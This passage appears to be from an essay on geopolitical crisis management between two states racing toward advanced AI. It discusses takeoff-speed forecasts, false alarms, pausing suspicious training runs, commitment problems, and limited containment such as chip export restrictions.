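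Forecasts of how fast AI would improve itself differ even more. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time for an inquiry. They also cite a critic who expects days to weeks. A would then have no time to investigate first and would have to choose between acting on weak evidence and setting its red line much earlier.

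Fear of losing the chance to act can itself cause a false alarm. Leaders who believe they have only weeks will act on weaker evidence, and they may underestimate the chance that nothing is happening. B can reduce this pressure by slowing or pausing a suspicious run while A checks it. The delay does little harm to B if it is innocent, but a guilty B loses surprise, so a willingness to pause is some evidence of innocence.

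Proving innocence over a longer period is harder. Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to reassuring rivals. The consequences that deter a country from breaking a promise today may not deter it once AI has made it far more powerful, and the leaders who made the promise may lose office or change their minds. Patell and Guest suggest commitments that would make it difficult or impossible to use AI to threaten another country's survival, though some of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

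A can also choose a response between waiting and attacking. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state is hostile. If the declining state cooperates fully, a hostile rising state gains by acting friendly until it is strong. Limited containment reduces that gain, which makes friendly behavior better evidence of friendly intentions. In the model, this evidence is enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large. For A, containment might mean restricting chip sales while an inquiry continues. If A's suspicion was mistaken, an innocent B would lose some chips, which A could supply later, rather than a data center.
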